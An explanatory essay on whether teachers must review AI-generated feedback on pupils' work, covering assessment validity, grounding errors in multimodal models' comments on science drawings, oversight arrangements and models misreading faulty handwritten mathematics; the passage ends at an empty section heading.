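# Human oversight of AI feedback in education: when better prompts are not enough for tutoring and assessment without review

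## AI feedback, validity and teacher oversight: the basic ideas

AI feedback in education is commentary on a student's work that a computer model writes. Software has scored essays for decades, but each of the older programs handled one kind of task. Newer tools rely on general-purpose models that can also draft emails and write code. Many accept photographs, so a pupil can photograph a page of algebra and get a paragraph of comments in seconds. Teachers do not always review these comments before the pupil sees them. Whether they need to depends partly on whether careful instructions can prevent the models' mistakes. It also depends on the teachers, who are short of time and miss mistakes themselves.

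Formative feedback means comments intended to help a student improve the work or the understanding behind it. A mark that counts goes on record and decides a grade, a place on a course or a certificate. The same comment can serve either purpose. For example, "Your second step drops a minus sign" is formative feedback on homework, but on an exam script it explains why the student lost a mark.

Wrong marks and wrong comments also cause different kinds of harm. A wrong mark stays on the record, but exam boards and schools usually have a procedure for challenging it. A wrong comment can lead a pupil to rub out a correct line, and probably nobody keeps a record of that. People tend to call formative feedback low-stakes, which is fair for any single comment, but a pupil may receive hundreds of them and has to judge whether each is right, despite having needed help in the first place.

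It also helps to distinguish tutoring, which tries to change what a student understands, from assessment, which tries to find out what that is. But tutoring includes assessment, because a tutor has to judge where the student went wrong to choose a sensible hint. The ideas that test designers have worked out over the past century therefore apply to tutoring as well. Unlike an examiner, a tutor who can't make out a line of the student's work can ask about it.

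### Validity, and what gets into a score

The central idea from testing is validity, which Samuel Messick defined in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. He wrote that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such". For example, a spelling test can support the conclusion that a child spells well without supporting the conclusion that the child writes well.

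*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidance of three American professional bodies, also holds that every proposed use of a score needs its own evidence. Evidence that an AI system's scores match teachers' scores therefore doesn't establish that its comments help anyone learn. The current edition dates from 2014. In June 2026 one of the three bodies, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), reported in its *President's Message* that a revision was on track for public comment in early fall. Zahner reports that members who answered an NCME survey had asked for the new edition to address AI and automation.

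The construct is the knowledge or skill that an assessor wants to measure, such as understanding of evaporation. Messick described two ways an assessment can measure it poorly. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment leaves out part of the construct or part of the evidence for it. Construct-irrelevant variance is systematic variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. His example is a test of subject knowledge with text so difficult that poor readers score below what they know. Irrelevant influences can also raise scores, as when some pupils already know a reading passage well.

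A simple equation separates the parts of a score:

score = construct + irrelevant influence + random error

In an invented example, the three parts of a test score vary independently across a year group. Their variances (a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean) are 8 for the construct, understanding, 1.5 for the irrelevant influence and 0.5 for random error. Variances of uncorrelated parts add up, so the scores have a variance of 10. Understanding accounts for 80% of that variance, the irrelevant influence for 15% and random error for 5%.

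The 15% is hard to notice. Messick called this kind of variance "excess reliable variance", and the word "reliable" matters. If the same system marks the same scripts again, the construct part comes back and so does the irrelevant part. Only the luck changes. The two sets of marks would correlate at 0.95, and a school that tested only for consistency would be pleased. Averaging doesn't help either. Four markings of every script cut the error variance to 0.125, and the irrelevant share creeps up to 15.6%. (These tidy shares depend on the parts being uncorrelated. If pupils who understand less also write less legibly, the two influences overlap and no single percentage describes the irrelevant one.)

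Suppose two pupils in that year group, Maya and Tom, understand evaporation equally well, and their understanding is worth 14 marks out of 20. Each draws particles leaving a puddle, with arrows to show the movement, but Maya uses black pen and Tom uses hard pencil. Maya's pen has no effect on her mark. Tom's faint lines put him one standard deviation below average on the irrelevant influence, which lowers his mark by about 1.2. The loss is small, but it happens every time to Tom and never to Maya.

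The comments can differ far more than the marks. Maya might get a question about why puddles dry faster on windy days, while Tom might be advised to add arrows showing where the particles go, which he has already drawn. A false absence is a comment that says something is missing, or asks for it, when the student has already included it. Besides the 1.2 marks, Tom is told to redo finished work and doesn't get the question that would have stretched him.

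Tom's case could fit either of Messick's headings. It is underrepresentation because part of the evidence never entered the judgement, and construct-irrelevant variance because the loss fell on pupils with faint handwriting. Messick said that both threats operate in all assessments. It is also not always obvious what counts as irrelevant. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers had named "mathematical power". Similarly, a teacher of technical drawing could reasonably mark Tom down for faint handwriting, but a science teacher who wants to know what he understands about evaporation could not. The *Standards* use nearly the same example, stating that the quality of handwriting is irrelevant to judging the content of an essay.

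Messick and the *Standards* developed these terms for scores, and applying them to comments is a modest extension. Messick used "score" for any summary of observed performance, including qualitative summaries, and he thought the actions that follow from a score also needed justifying. Still, a paragraph of advice has no variance until someone codes it, for instance by counting the false absences each pupil receives. Unlike a score, a comment can also fail when the model has judged the drawing correctly, because it may give the answer away or offer advice that a twelve-year-old can't use. Validity theory is good at exposing misjudged drawings, but testing whether the advice helps pupils learn takes a different sort of experiment.

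### How a model turns a drawing into a comment

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in images as well as text. When Tom photographs his drawing, software typically shrinks the photo to a size the model accepts, divides it into small squares and converts each square into a long list of numbers. It also splits the prompt, the written request that accompanies the picture ("Comment on this pupil's drawing of evaporation"), into words and pieces of words, and converts each of those into a list of numbers. A neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, combines all these lists and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the network's output signals the end of the comment.

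Tom's arrows can disappear at the first step, when shrinking the photo blends a thin grey line into the paper. They can also remain visible after the shrinking but have too little effect on the calculation to change the comment. The comment will be fluent in both cases, because training made fluent text likely whatever the picture shows. Some models generate intermediate reasoning first, or crop and enlarge parts of the image, which can help them pick up small details. But nothing in the procedure compares the finished comment with the drawing unless someone adds that step.

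Older scoring engines were easier to inspect because their designers chose the features that counted, such as sentence length or key terms, and an expert could trace a mark back to them. Joanna Williamson compares these engines with newer systems in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator. She lists as unknown whether a general-purpose model working from a prompt bases its marks on features relevant to the construct, so someone has to investigate. The model may also give different outputs for the same answer. Williamson adds that research and industry guidance both treat agreement with human marks as insufficient on its own. If Tom's teachers also mark down faint pencil, a model can agree with them closely and be wrong in the same way.

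Schools are badly placed to do the investigating. *Testing Standards*, NCME's web page on the 2014 edition, describes a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate tools like automated essay scoring. General-purpose models have probably made this worse, since even a company that builds a marking tool on one usually doesn't control, and can't fully specify, the model's training data.

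### Prompts, further training and outside checks

People who want better feedback from such a model can change the request, change the model, or add something around it.

A prompt-level scaffold is an instruction or sequence of steps written into the prompt, without changing the model. Tom's teacher could tell the model to list everything it can find in the drawing, compare the list with the mark scheme, and comment only on what is missing from the list. This takes minutes and needs no technical skill. When it works, it's because the list becomes part of the text from which the model calculates the comment, so the model is less likely to request an arrow that is already on the list. But a scaffold can't recover an arrow that disappeared when the photo was shrunk. The model will leave that arrow off the list and then comment that it is missing.

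Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the task, which adjusts the numbers inside the network. A developer might collect thousands of pencil drawings with comments by good teachers and train the model until its output resembles theirs. Unlike a prompt, this can make the model more sensitive to faint lines. Fine-tuning takes data, money and expertise, and, as Williamson points out, a model trained on human marking can pick up the markers' biases. A model that works from a prompt alone avoids that risk, though it may carry other biases from its original training.

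Checks outside the model test its input or output without changing the prompt or the network. A program can measure a photo's contrast and have Tom retake it if the contrast is too low. A calculator can verify an arithmetic answer before a student sees a comment marking it wrong. A second model can compare the comment with the drawing, although it may well have the same weakness with pencil. A teacher who reads the comment is also an outside check, and the most expensive one.

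Williamson finds that current evidence supports no general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and that each use needs evidence from its own students, constructs and types of question. This weakens what she notes is much of the attraction of general-purpose models, that one system might serve many tasks and groups of students without separate building or training. If a prompt works in science for Maya's year group, that is little reason to trust it in history.

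### Four ways for a teacher to oversee the feedback

Suppose a model writes 120 comments on a week's homework and 12 of them are wrong. A teacher takes a minute to check each comment against the work and catches four out of five errors. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to illustrate how much the results of different oversight arrangements can vary.

Review before release means that a person approves, edits or replaces every message before a student gets it. Review of flagged cases means that the person checks only messages that a rule marks as doubtful, here 20 comments that include 6 of the 12 wrong ones. An audit means that the person checks a random sample, here 12 comments, usually after the students have received them. Correction on appeal means that the person checks a comment only after a student objects. Here two students object, and each case takes five minutes.

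| Arrangement | Teacher's time | Wrong comments that reach students |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 120 minutes | 2 or 3, which the teacher overlooked |
| Review of flagged cases | 20 minutes | About 7: the 6 that no rule flagged and 1 that the teacher overlooked |
| Audit of a sample | 12 minutes | All 12, though the audit may prevent later ones |
| Correction on appeal | 10 minutes | All 12, of which at most 2 get a correction |

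Review before release stops the most errors, but it takes two hours, which for some teachers is no quicker than writing brief comments themselves. Williamson makes the same point about exams, where human review can easily cancel the efficiency that justified using AI. Review also delays feedback, and a comment on Monday's homework that arrives on Thursday may be too late for the student to use. The figure of four out of five is also an assumption. People who check a machine's output all day may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. More errors would then get through, while the review would still take two hours.

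Reviewing only flagged cases is a good compromise if the flags catch the feedback that is wrong. The simplest rule uses the model's own confidence, but Williamson warns that such measures do not necessarily reflect real accuracy. For example, if the arrows in Tom's drawing left no trace in the numbers that entered the network, the model's output gives no sign of doubt about them, and Tom is confidently told that they are missing before a teacher can check. A rule based on the photo's contrast would do better, but pupils who write faintly would wait longer for their feedback, which is a small construct-irrelevant penalty.

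An audit can show how often the system fails and whether the failures cluster, for instance in pencil drawings, so that someone can fix the prompt or withdraw the tool. It does very little for the students in the current batch. If 12 of 120 comments are wrong, a random sample of 12 misses all of them about one time in four, so a clean audit in a single week is weak evidence that the system is reliable. A school that pools its samples over a term learns much more. For high-stakes marking, Williamson also mentions a more distant form of oversight, in which experts monitor the statistical properties of the marks instead of rereading scripts. This could reveal a drift in the averages but might miss a steady penalty on faint pencil. She leaves open how much human involvement is enough and calls it a key question for regulators.

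Appeals require almost no work until someone makes one. They suit exams better than homework because an exam candidate has a definite result and a reason to contest it. They also depend on the student knowing that the comment is wrong. Maya, who is sure of her arrows, might complain, but a less confident pupil would redraw them. A student who gets AI feedback praising a mistake has no reason to object.

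## Feedback on science drawings: what a better prompt fixes

Tom and his vanishing arrows are an invented case. Bewersdorff, Yuruk and Zhai (2026), in *Simulating Validity*, counted how often the same thing happens to real pupils and tried the simplest remedy, telling the model to list what is in a drawing before commenting on it. The instruction helped quite a lot, but a third of the comments still contained at least one statement that didn't match the drawing. The paper concludes that such systems "should only operate under human oversight". The error counts are convincing, but the conclusion is easier to dispute because the study had no human feedback for comparison and didn't follow what pupils did next.

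### 150 drawings and two prompts

The drawings came from a middle-school unit on kinetic molecular theory, which explains heating, melting and boiling by the motion of particles. Pupils had to draw what the particles do when red dye spreads through water, a balloon expands or contracts, a solid such as butter warms up, water condenses, or water boils. Each drawing had a competence level from 1 to 3, with 51 at the lowest level, 42 in the middle and 57 at the top.

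In January 2026 the researchers sent every drawing to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 twice. One prompt asked for feedback straight away. The other told the model to first list the objects in the drawing, their attributes and the relations between them, and then base its feedback on that inventory. Any teacher could type in this inventory-first prompt.

The researchers then checked all 300 comments against the drawings for grounding errors, meaning statements that don't match what the pupil's work shows. They looked for four kinds:

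- Object mismatch: the comment mentions an object that isn't in the drawing.
- Attribute mismatch: the comment gets a colour, size or state wrong.
- Relation mismatch: the comment gets the arrangement wrong, such as which way an arrow points or what is inside what.
- False absence: the comment overlooks something the pupil has drawn, as with Tom's arrows.

A comment with at least one of these errors counted as flawed. The paper illustrates this with two examples. One pupil had drawn butter particles with motion arrows before and after heating, but the feedback asked for "small vibration arrows". Another had drawn water molecules on a mirror and in the air, with different arrows for their kinetic energy, but the feedback said that this was missing. Both errors are false absences on top-level drawings, and both occurred despite the inventory.

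The condensation example is clear, but the butter example is slightly less so, because particles in solid butter vibrate in place and a science teacher might reasonably want arrows that specifically show vibration. Two researchers independently coded the comments on 15 of the drawings and agreed 94% of the time, so borderline cases like this one probably change the counts only slightly.

### Fewer errors, but some new ones

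The table gives the number of comments, out of 150 for each prompt, that contained each kind of error. Some comments contained several.

| Error | Immediate feedback | Inventory first |
|---|---|---|
| Object mismatch | 7 (4.7%) | 8 (5.3%) |
| Attribute mismatch | 11 (7.3%) | 4 (2.7%) |
| Relation mismatch | 22 (14.7%) | 10 (6.7%) |
| False absence | 58 (38.7%) | 40 (26.7%) |
| At least one error | 74 (49.3%) | 50 (33.3%) |

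Comments grew from about 76 words to about 90 while errors per word fell by nearly half, so the improvement didn't come from writing less. Object mismatches were the only errors that didn't fall, though with so few cases the study could easily have missed a modest change.

These are net figures, and some pupils would have been better off without the inventory. The paper doesn't report how many, but the number can be worked out from its significance tests. It used McNemar's test, which depends only on the drawings that lost or gained an error when the prompt changed. For false absences, the net change is 18 drawings and the p-value (the probability of a split at least that lopsided by luck alone) is 0.003. The only combination that fits both numbers in the exact version of the test is 26 drawings that lost a false absence and 8 that gained one. The paper's p-values for attribute and relation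 mismatches also fit the exact version. Some of the 8 may reflect random variation in the model's output rather than the change of prompt, since the researchers generated only one comment per drawing with each prompt.

In a class of 30 with a similar mix of drawings, the inventory-first prompt would leave about ten flawed comments, eight of which would ask for something the pupil had already drawn or call it missing. Immediate feedback would produce about fifteen flawed comments, twelve of them with this same error. In any one class, the number of flawed comments from the inventory-first prompt could easily vary by chance from six to fourteen.

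A teacher who skims the 30 comments won't spot the ten flawed ones, because they read like the others. Bewersdorff and colleagues measured each comment's length and its density of physical terms, spatial terms and hedges. They tried to predict which comments were flawed from the task, the competence level and the prompt, then added the wording measures to see if the predictions improved. The wording barely raised the AUC, from 0.746 to 0.755. The AUC is the probability that the prediction ranks a random flawed comment as riskier than a random sound one, and 0.5 is chance. Only length showed a consistent link. Each extra word went with 4.6% higher odds of a false absence, so ten extra words went with odds more than 50% higher.

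The 0.746 matters more than the tiny gain because it means the task and the quality of the drawing already predict moderately well whether a comment is wrong.

### Better drawings got worse feedback

False absences rose steeply with competence. With both prompts pooled, 13% of comments on level 1 drawings contained at least one, compared with 33% at level 2 and 50% at level 3. Errors that contradicted the drawing rose much less, from 0.17 to 0.24 per comment.

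It's tempting to conclude that the model is bad at judging good work. But richer drawings also contain more to overlook, as Bewersdorff and colleagues point out, and this could explain the whole pattern. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of wrongly treating any given element as missing. The chance of at least one false absence in a drawing with *n* elements is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which comes to 14% for 3 elements, 34% for 8 and 51% for 14. The element counts are invented, but they reproduce the study's figures almost exactly without any special weakness for good drawings.

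Another possible reason is that a model that has to comment on a nearly complete drawing must find something to suggest, and the usual suggestions (add arrows, show how fast the particles move) are things a good drawing already has. If so, allowing the model to answer "nothing is missing" might help more at level 3 than a longer inventory would, and this would be easy to test.

Whatever the reason, the pupils with the best drawings are the most likely to be told to redo finished work. But *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) found the opposite in mathematics, where models did worse on pupils' incorrect work.

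The rate of false absences also varied by task. It was 0.50 for condensation and 0.19 for boiling, although the mix of levels in each set of drawings would predict about a third. So even within one unit on particles, the error rate on one topic is a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Irrelevant variance or missing evidence?

Bewersdorff and colleagues describe these failures as construct-irrelevant variance, because the model's training influences feedback that should depend on the pupil's drawing. That description suits the paper's hypothetical example of a pupil who draws a plain circle, labels it an animal cell and gets praise for a nucleus that isn't in the drawing.

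A false absence is a different sort of failure because the judgement leaves out evidence that is in the drawing. In Messick's terms, this is construct underrepresentation. The paper describes it in nearly the same way, as a failure to incorporate what the pupil depicted.

The loss fell on pupils with faint handwriting in Tom's case but, more strangely, on pupils with better drawings in the study. The drawings are meant to show competence, so an error that grows with competence partly hides the difference between strong and weak pupils. If a teacher ranked pupils by how many elements the feedback told them to add, accurate feedback would put a drawing that lacks four elements and one that lacks none four apart. With false absences at the study's rates for levels 1 and 3, the average gap shrinks to about 3.6.

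To show the ordinary kind of irrelevant variance, researchers would have to compare equally competent drawings that differ in something like pencil or pen. They would probably find some, but this study didn't include that comparison. A school needs a sharper photo or a closer look at part of the page if evidence from the drawing is getting lost, but if the model's habits are getting into the feedback, it makes more sense to require evidence from the drawing for every claim.

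### Three proposed causes

The paper's name for a mismatch between a picture and the text about it is modal decoupling, and it offers three possible causes.

One problem is a gap between how a model represents images and text. The model turns both into lists of numbers that work like positions in a space. Ideally, a drawn arrow and the word "arrow" would be close together. But earlier research found that images tend to cluster in one region and text in another, so a fine detail of a drawing may have no close match in words.

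Another is a bias towards text. Training adjusts a network in whatever direction reduces its errors fastest, and patterns in text are easier to learn than patterns in images. Once the text alone gives good predictions, further training does little to improve how the network uses the picture. The result would be advice that suits drawings of butter in general, whatever this pupil drew.

The last is fading attention, where attention means the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of input affects the next word. As a comment gets longer, the model bases each new word more on its own text and less on the picture.

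The study tested none of these three explanations, as its authors acknowledge. They looked only at the finished comments, where a false absence would look the same under all three. It would also look the same if the arrow had disappeared when software shrank the photo.

Newer evidence on fading attention is mixed. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked attention in eight open models. Attention to the image peaked within the first few dozen words or word pieces of an answer and then declined, as the theory predicts. But when they deleted the image partway through the answer, accuracy barely fell, even when the deletion removed as much as 59% of the prompt. The models had apparently already extracted the necessary information. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), however, found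 that invented content was markedly more common among the 30% of words with the least attention to the image. This association doesn't show that low attention caused the inventions.

The two findings are compatible if models gather visual details early and can't easily recover what they missed. Missed details would matter little on a benchmark question that depends on one angle in a diagram, but they would matter more in feedback on a particle drawing, where any arrow might be important.

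### Why a list helps, and why it stops helping

An inventory puts the details the model has detected in a drawing into the text it uses to generate its advice. This should work whichever of the proposed causes is right. This explanation also fits the results, since attribute and relation mismatches each fell by more than half, and both involve details that a model can list once and reuse.

But the inventory can't include an arrow the model has overlooked, and if it includes a particle that isn't there, the model may comment on it. Bewersdorff and colleagues suggest this is why object mismatches didn't fall, since a list can't correct a failure to identify the objects.

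Someone could check this by reading the inventories. If the overlooked arrows appear in them, the model is failing to use its own inventory, and a stricter prompt might fix that. If they don't appear, better instructions for using the inventory won't help. The paper doesn't report how often each happens. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* found that models judged the correctness of pupils' work better when they had accurate descriptions written by people, which suggests that an inventory is useful to the extent that it is accurate.

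Showing the model the picture again may help more than having it reread the list. Peng, Lv and Hu (2026) argue in *ReGround* that a model can't recover a lost visual detail by rereading its own text. They had models write a note on what to re-examine and then showed them the image again. Specific notes improved results substantially, but a generic instruction to look again could make results worse than no second look, because the model sometimes abandoned a correct answer. For Tom's drawing, "check for arrows beside the particles before asking for them" is therefore more promising than "look again carefully". However, the gains came partly from further training, and the tests used mathematics problems and other visual puzzles, so a teacher can't count on the same benefit from a prompt alone.

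The strongest evidence that prompting could achieve more comes from *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026). A structured dialogue corrected 82% of the errors that three models made on physics problems with images, including all the visual processing errors. But the models were solving problems, and their answers are easier to check than comments on a child's drawing. The 82% also covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the same dialogue would make a model change a right one. That risk matters here because two thirds of the comments are already sound. Still, one inventory prompt is too little evidence to conclude that prompting has reached its limit.

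### A slightly newer model

GPT-5.1 is no longer current, and repeating the study with a model from late 2026 could well find fewer errors. The closest test of a later model used a different kind of drawing. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to mark a university computer graphics exam in April 2026. One question asked students to draw the shapes that three graphics commands would produce from five given points. The model had a mark scheme, detailed rules and reference images of the correct answers, which is far more help than an inventory prompt provides.

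AlGhamdi, who taught the course, judged the feedback accurate for 3 of the 11 drawings that had lost marks and 5 of the 9 that had earned full marks. For every other type of question, more than 90% of the feedback was accurate. Sometimes the model responded to a student's notes on the page instead of the drawing. When it marked another 15 papers twice, a week apart, only 5 drawings got the same mark both times.

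Twenty drawings and a single judge are weak evidence. Feedback can also be inaccurate without containing a grounding error, for instance if it explains a graphics command badly. But the result suggests that the problem with drawings isn't limited to GPT-5.1 or to a short prompt. It also shows how easily a school could miss the problem. The model's total marks correlated at 0.97 with AlGhamdi's own because the drawing question was worth only 3 marks out of 20.

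### Checks outside the model

Bewersdorff and colleagues would prefer a system that builds a structured record of the drawing and checks every claim against it. Latif, Khan and Zhai (2025) had already built something close to this in *SketchMind*. In their system, a model converts the mark scheme and the pupil's drawing into separate graphs, which are networks of linked concepts such as "dye particle" and "slower motion". A conventional program compares the two graphs, and the feedback covers whatever the pupil's graph lacks.

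Latif and his co-authors tried this on 3,575 drawings from the same family of tasks. With GPT-4o, the share of drawings the system put at the right competence level rose from 55.6% to 77.1%, and with the newer GPT-4.1 it rose from 77.4% to 90.2%. These are large gains, though switching to the newer model without graphs helped as much as adding graphs to the older one. The study didn't count false absences. A multimodal model builds the pupil's graph, so any arrow it overlooks will still be reported as missing.

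Bansal (2026), in *Sketch2Feedback*, took the detection of errors away from the language model altogether. The system works in four steps:

1. Conventional image-processing software finds arrows, wires and components.
2. A program arranges them into a graph, with links between shapes that are close together.
3. A set of rules checks the graph against the exercise. For example, a circuit may need a connection to ground, or the forces on a stationary block may need to balance.
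4. A small multimodal model receives the list of broken rules and puts it into words for the student.

If the software finds no broken rule, the student is told that the diagram looks correct. The language model only puts the listed faults into words, which is meant to stop it from inventing any.

Using 40 force diagrams and 40 circuit diagrams, Bansal compared this pipeline with a multimodal model that did the whole job from a single prompt. The F1 score in the table combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the system reports, and a perfect score is 1.

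| | Rule-checking pipeline | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, force diagrams | 0.263 | 0.471 |
| F1 score, circuits | 0.329 | 0.038 |
| Invented-error rate, force diagrams | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Invented-error rate, circuits | 0.925 | 0.750 |

The pipeline lost the comparison on force diagrams and won it on circuits, but its rate of invented errors, 0.925, was alarming. The meaning of that rate is a little unclear, because Bansal defines it as the share of reported errors that weren't real, but the paper also gives the pipeline a precision of 0.522 on circuits, which means that about half of its reported errors were real. Since 0.925 is exactly 37 out of 40, it may be the share of diagrams with at least one invented error, which would still be terrible for a class.

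The error came from the image-processing software, not the language model. The software detected shapes that weren't there, which made the list of faults wrong, and the model accurately put that list into words. The pipeline's advice on circuits also scored 5 out of 5 for being actionable, because a precise instruction to fix a fault scores well whether or not the fault exists.

The pipeline also failed to identify any missing forces. When software detects no arrow, it can't distinguish an arrow the student left out from one it overlooked. This is the same problem of false absence, but in a part of the system that doesn't use a language model.

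These results don't rule out outside checks. The diagrams were computer-generated, the models were small and old, and a better detector might change the results completely. Bansal's design makes the detector easy to replace because each mistake can be traced to one step. But real drawings vary more than generated ones, and it's harder to write rules for a child's picture of melting butter than for a circuit. A rule check can catch a careless sentence in the feedback, but when the software can't find a pupil's arrows, only a more accurate reading of the drawing will help.

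### Whether a teacher has to read every comment

The study gives schools good reason not to send comments from this model and these prompts straight to pupils. Even with the better prompt, about one comment in four would wrongly say that something is missing from the drawing, and no filter based on wording would find those comments.

The study included no human feedback, so it doesn't show that a teacher would do better, and teachers commenting on 30 drawings in an evening overlook arrows too. The researchers also didn't test whether teachers would catch the model's errors, or observe how pupils reacted. A pupil might rub out correct arrows and redraw them, or might realise they had already done what the feedback asked and carry on. The conclusion also refers to "such systems" in general, although the study tested only one model with one scaffold.

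A teacher could use a drawing's competence level to choose which comments to review. At the study's rates, a teacher who read only the comments on level 3 drawings would read 38% of all comments and catch about 58% of the false absences. In the class of 30, three or four false absences would still reach students unreviewed.

But someone has to know the level of each drawing first. A trained scoring model might help. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Automated Assessment of Student-Drawn Scientific Models*, fine-tuned a small image model to place drawings from six similar tasks at one of three levels, and it was right 79% of the time. The model scores 20 altered versions of each drawing, such as crops and rotations, and the system can pass the drawing to a person if the scores don't clearly favor one level. A school could send the doubtful drawings and the best ones to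 a teacher and release the comments on the rest without review. But Fang and colleagues tested scores, not comments, and a drawing that is easy to place at level 3 can still get a comment asking for arrows it already has.

How much the errors matter depends on what pupils do with the comments, and evidence on this is starting to come from classrooms. *Classroom Implementation of an Online Science Modeling Environment* describes how 179 fourth graders in nine classrooms used ScienceSketch, an online drawing platform, in spring 2025. The platform uses a multimodal AI model to give pupils immediate guidance for revising their science models. Observations and interviews suggested that the platform was workable and that pupils engaged with it, and preliminary findings hinted that revising a drawing after the feedback could help them learn.

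A randomised trial by the research organisation WestEd should be more informative. *Studying ScienceSketch* describes a design in which half the teachers use the platform at least once a week, while the other half teach as usual and get access later. Pupils in both groups take science tests. WestEd planned eight weeks of use during the 2025–26 school year. The trial could find a benefit even if a third of the comments were flawed, because the sound comments and the redrawing itself might help pupils more than the flawed comments harm them. An average benefit could also hide a loss among the pupils with the best drawings, so the researchers would need to report results by level to rule that out.

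## Handwritten mathematics and pupils who make mistakes

*The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* reports that the 11 models it covers, all released in 2025, described handwritten mathematics less accurately when it contained a mistake. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower for faulty work than for correct work on the same problem. With the particle drawings, the best work was most often wrongly described as missing something, but in mathematics the pupils at risk are the ones who most need help. A comment that overlooks their mistake leaves it uncorrected.

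### Questions about 2,030 pages

DrawEduMath contains 2,030 images of pupils' answers to 188 maths problems, from kindergarten to the end of high school. Baral, Lucy and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *DrawEduMath* to test whether multimodal models could help teachers who must look through many pictures of pupils' work. The pupils drew on a screen or photographed their paper for ASSISTments, an online learning platform. An estimated 85% of the images came from American schools that receive federal money to support low-income pupils.

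Teachers described each image and wrote roughly 11,600 question-answer pairs. Two language models produced another 44,400 pairs by rewording the teachers' descriptions. Nearly four in five questions are only about what is on the page. About one in twelve is about whether the work is right or what is wrong with it, and the rest are about how the pupil made the image. In one problem, pupils have to show x < 5/2 on a number line. A descriptive question might be which way the pupil's arrow points, and a question about correctness might be whether that is the right way.

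Three AI judges compared each answer with the reference answer on a scale from 1 (quite different) to 4 (basically the same). A rating of 3 or 4 counted as correct, and the majority decided. The judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, which is good but leaves room for wrong verdicts. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models under test. That might raise their scores, but it doesn't obviously favour correct work over faulty work.

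The researchers sorted the pages by teachers' answers to a question that accompanied every image, "What errors does the student make in their response?" GPT-5-mini labeled each answer as reporting an error or not, and its labels almost always matched a manual check of 200 examples. A page with a single mistake counted as faulty, even if the rest was correct.

### The gap on the same problem

Comparing a model's average accuracy on correct and incorrect work could mislead, because pupils make more mistakes on hard problems, and hard problems may also produce pictures that are harder to describe. For example, a hypothetical model might describe a simple number line with 90% accuracy when the work is correct and 82% when it isn't, and a complicated graph with 60% and 52% accuracy. If eight pupils in ten get the number line right but only two in ten get the graph right, the model is 84% accurate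 on all the correct work and 58% accurate on all the incorrect work. The overall gap is 26 points, although the gap on each problem is only 8.

The researchers removed this distortion with a fixed-effects regression, which compares a model's accuracy on correct and faulty answers to the same problem, then combines those differences into one figure for the model. The gap was smallest for GPT-5, at about 6 percentage points (0.0585), and largest for Llama 4 Scout, at about 10 (0.1013). OpenAI's o4-mini was close to GPT-5, and the gaps for the other eight models were between 8 and 9.5 points. All of these gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

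These figures cover only the descriptive questions. A model could answer all of them perfectly without knowing whether the maths was right.

### Untidy pages or a wrong expectation

Pupils who make mistakes might also write less neatly or take worse photos, and comparing answers to the same problem doesn't rule that out. So the lead author redrew 336 images with a digital pen, one correct and one faulty answer per problem, keeping each pupil's layout. Four models then answered questions about the clean copies. The table gives the gap between correct and faulty work in percentage points, along with the result of another test of the same models.

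| Model | Gap, original images | Gap, redrawn images | Wrong descriptions of faulty work that matched correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 | 9.6 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.2 | 7.3 | 31% |

Accuracy generally rose on the clean copies, but the gap remained in all four models. It shrank in three, including by two fifths in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so untidiness may account for part of it. With only 336 images, some of that shrinkage could be due to chance. The lead author consulted the teachers' descriptions when a page was ambiguous, which may have made some faulty work clearer in the copies than in the originals.

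The last column tests a different explanation. While reading the models' mistakes, the researchers noticed that some wrong answers would have been right for a pupil who had solved the problem. One question asked how many squares a pupil had drawn to show the cups of red paint. The pupil had drawn 12, but the model answered 9, the number in a correct solution. Another question asked how many dots were in a pupil's array (a grid of rows and columns). The pupil hadn't drawn an array, but the model answered 12, the number of dots in a correct one. Among questions that applied to several pupils' work on the same problem, 29% to 35% of the models' wrong answers about incorrect work matched what most correct work showed.

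The third of wrong descriptions that match correct work could explain the whole gap. Suppose a page contains 100 details, and a model reads 70 correctly, garbles 16, and fills in the other 14 with whatever a correct solution would contain. On correct work all 14 are right, so the model scores 84%. On faulty work perhaps half of them are right, because a pupil who goes wrong usually gets part of the solution right. The score is then 77%, which is 7 points lower, and 7 of the 23 wrong descriptions, or 30%, match correct work. The numbers are invented, but they show that a model could produce both of the study's results while reading correct and faulty pages equally well. In this example, the 84% also overstates how well the model reads correct work, since 14 of the 84 right answers are guesses.

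The match rate is weak evidence because the study doesn't estimate how many matches would happen by chance. On a yes-or-no question, for instance, a wrong answer about faulty work will often be the answer that would be right if the work were correct, because there is only one other option. The researchers suggest a tendency to assume that work is correct as one possible explanation for the matches.

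### Corrections during transcription

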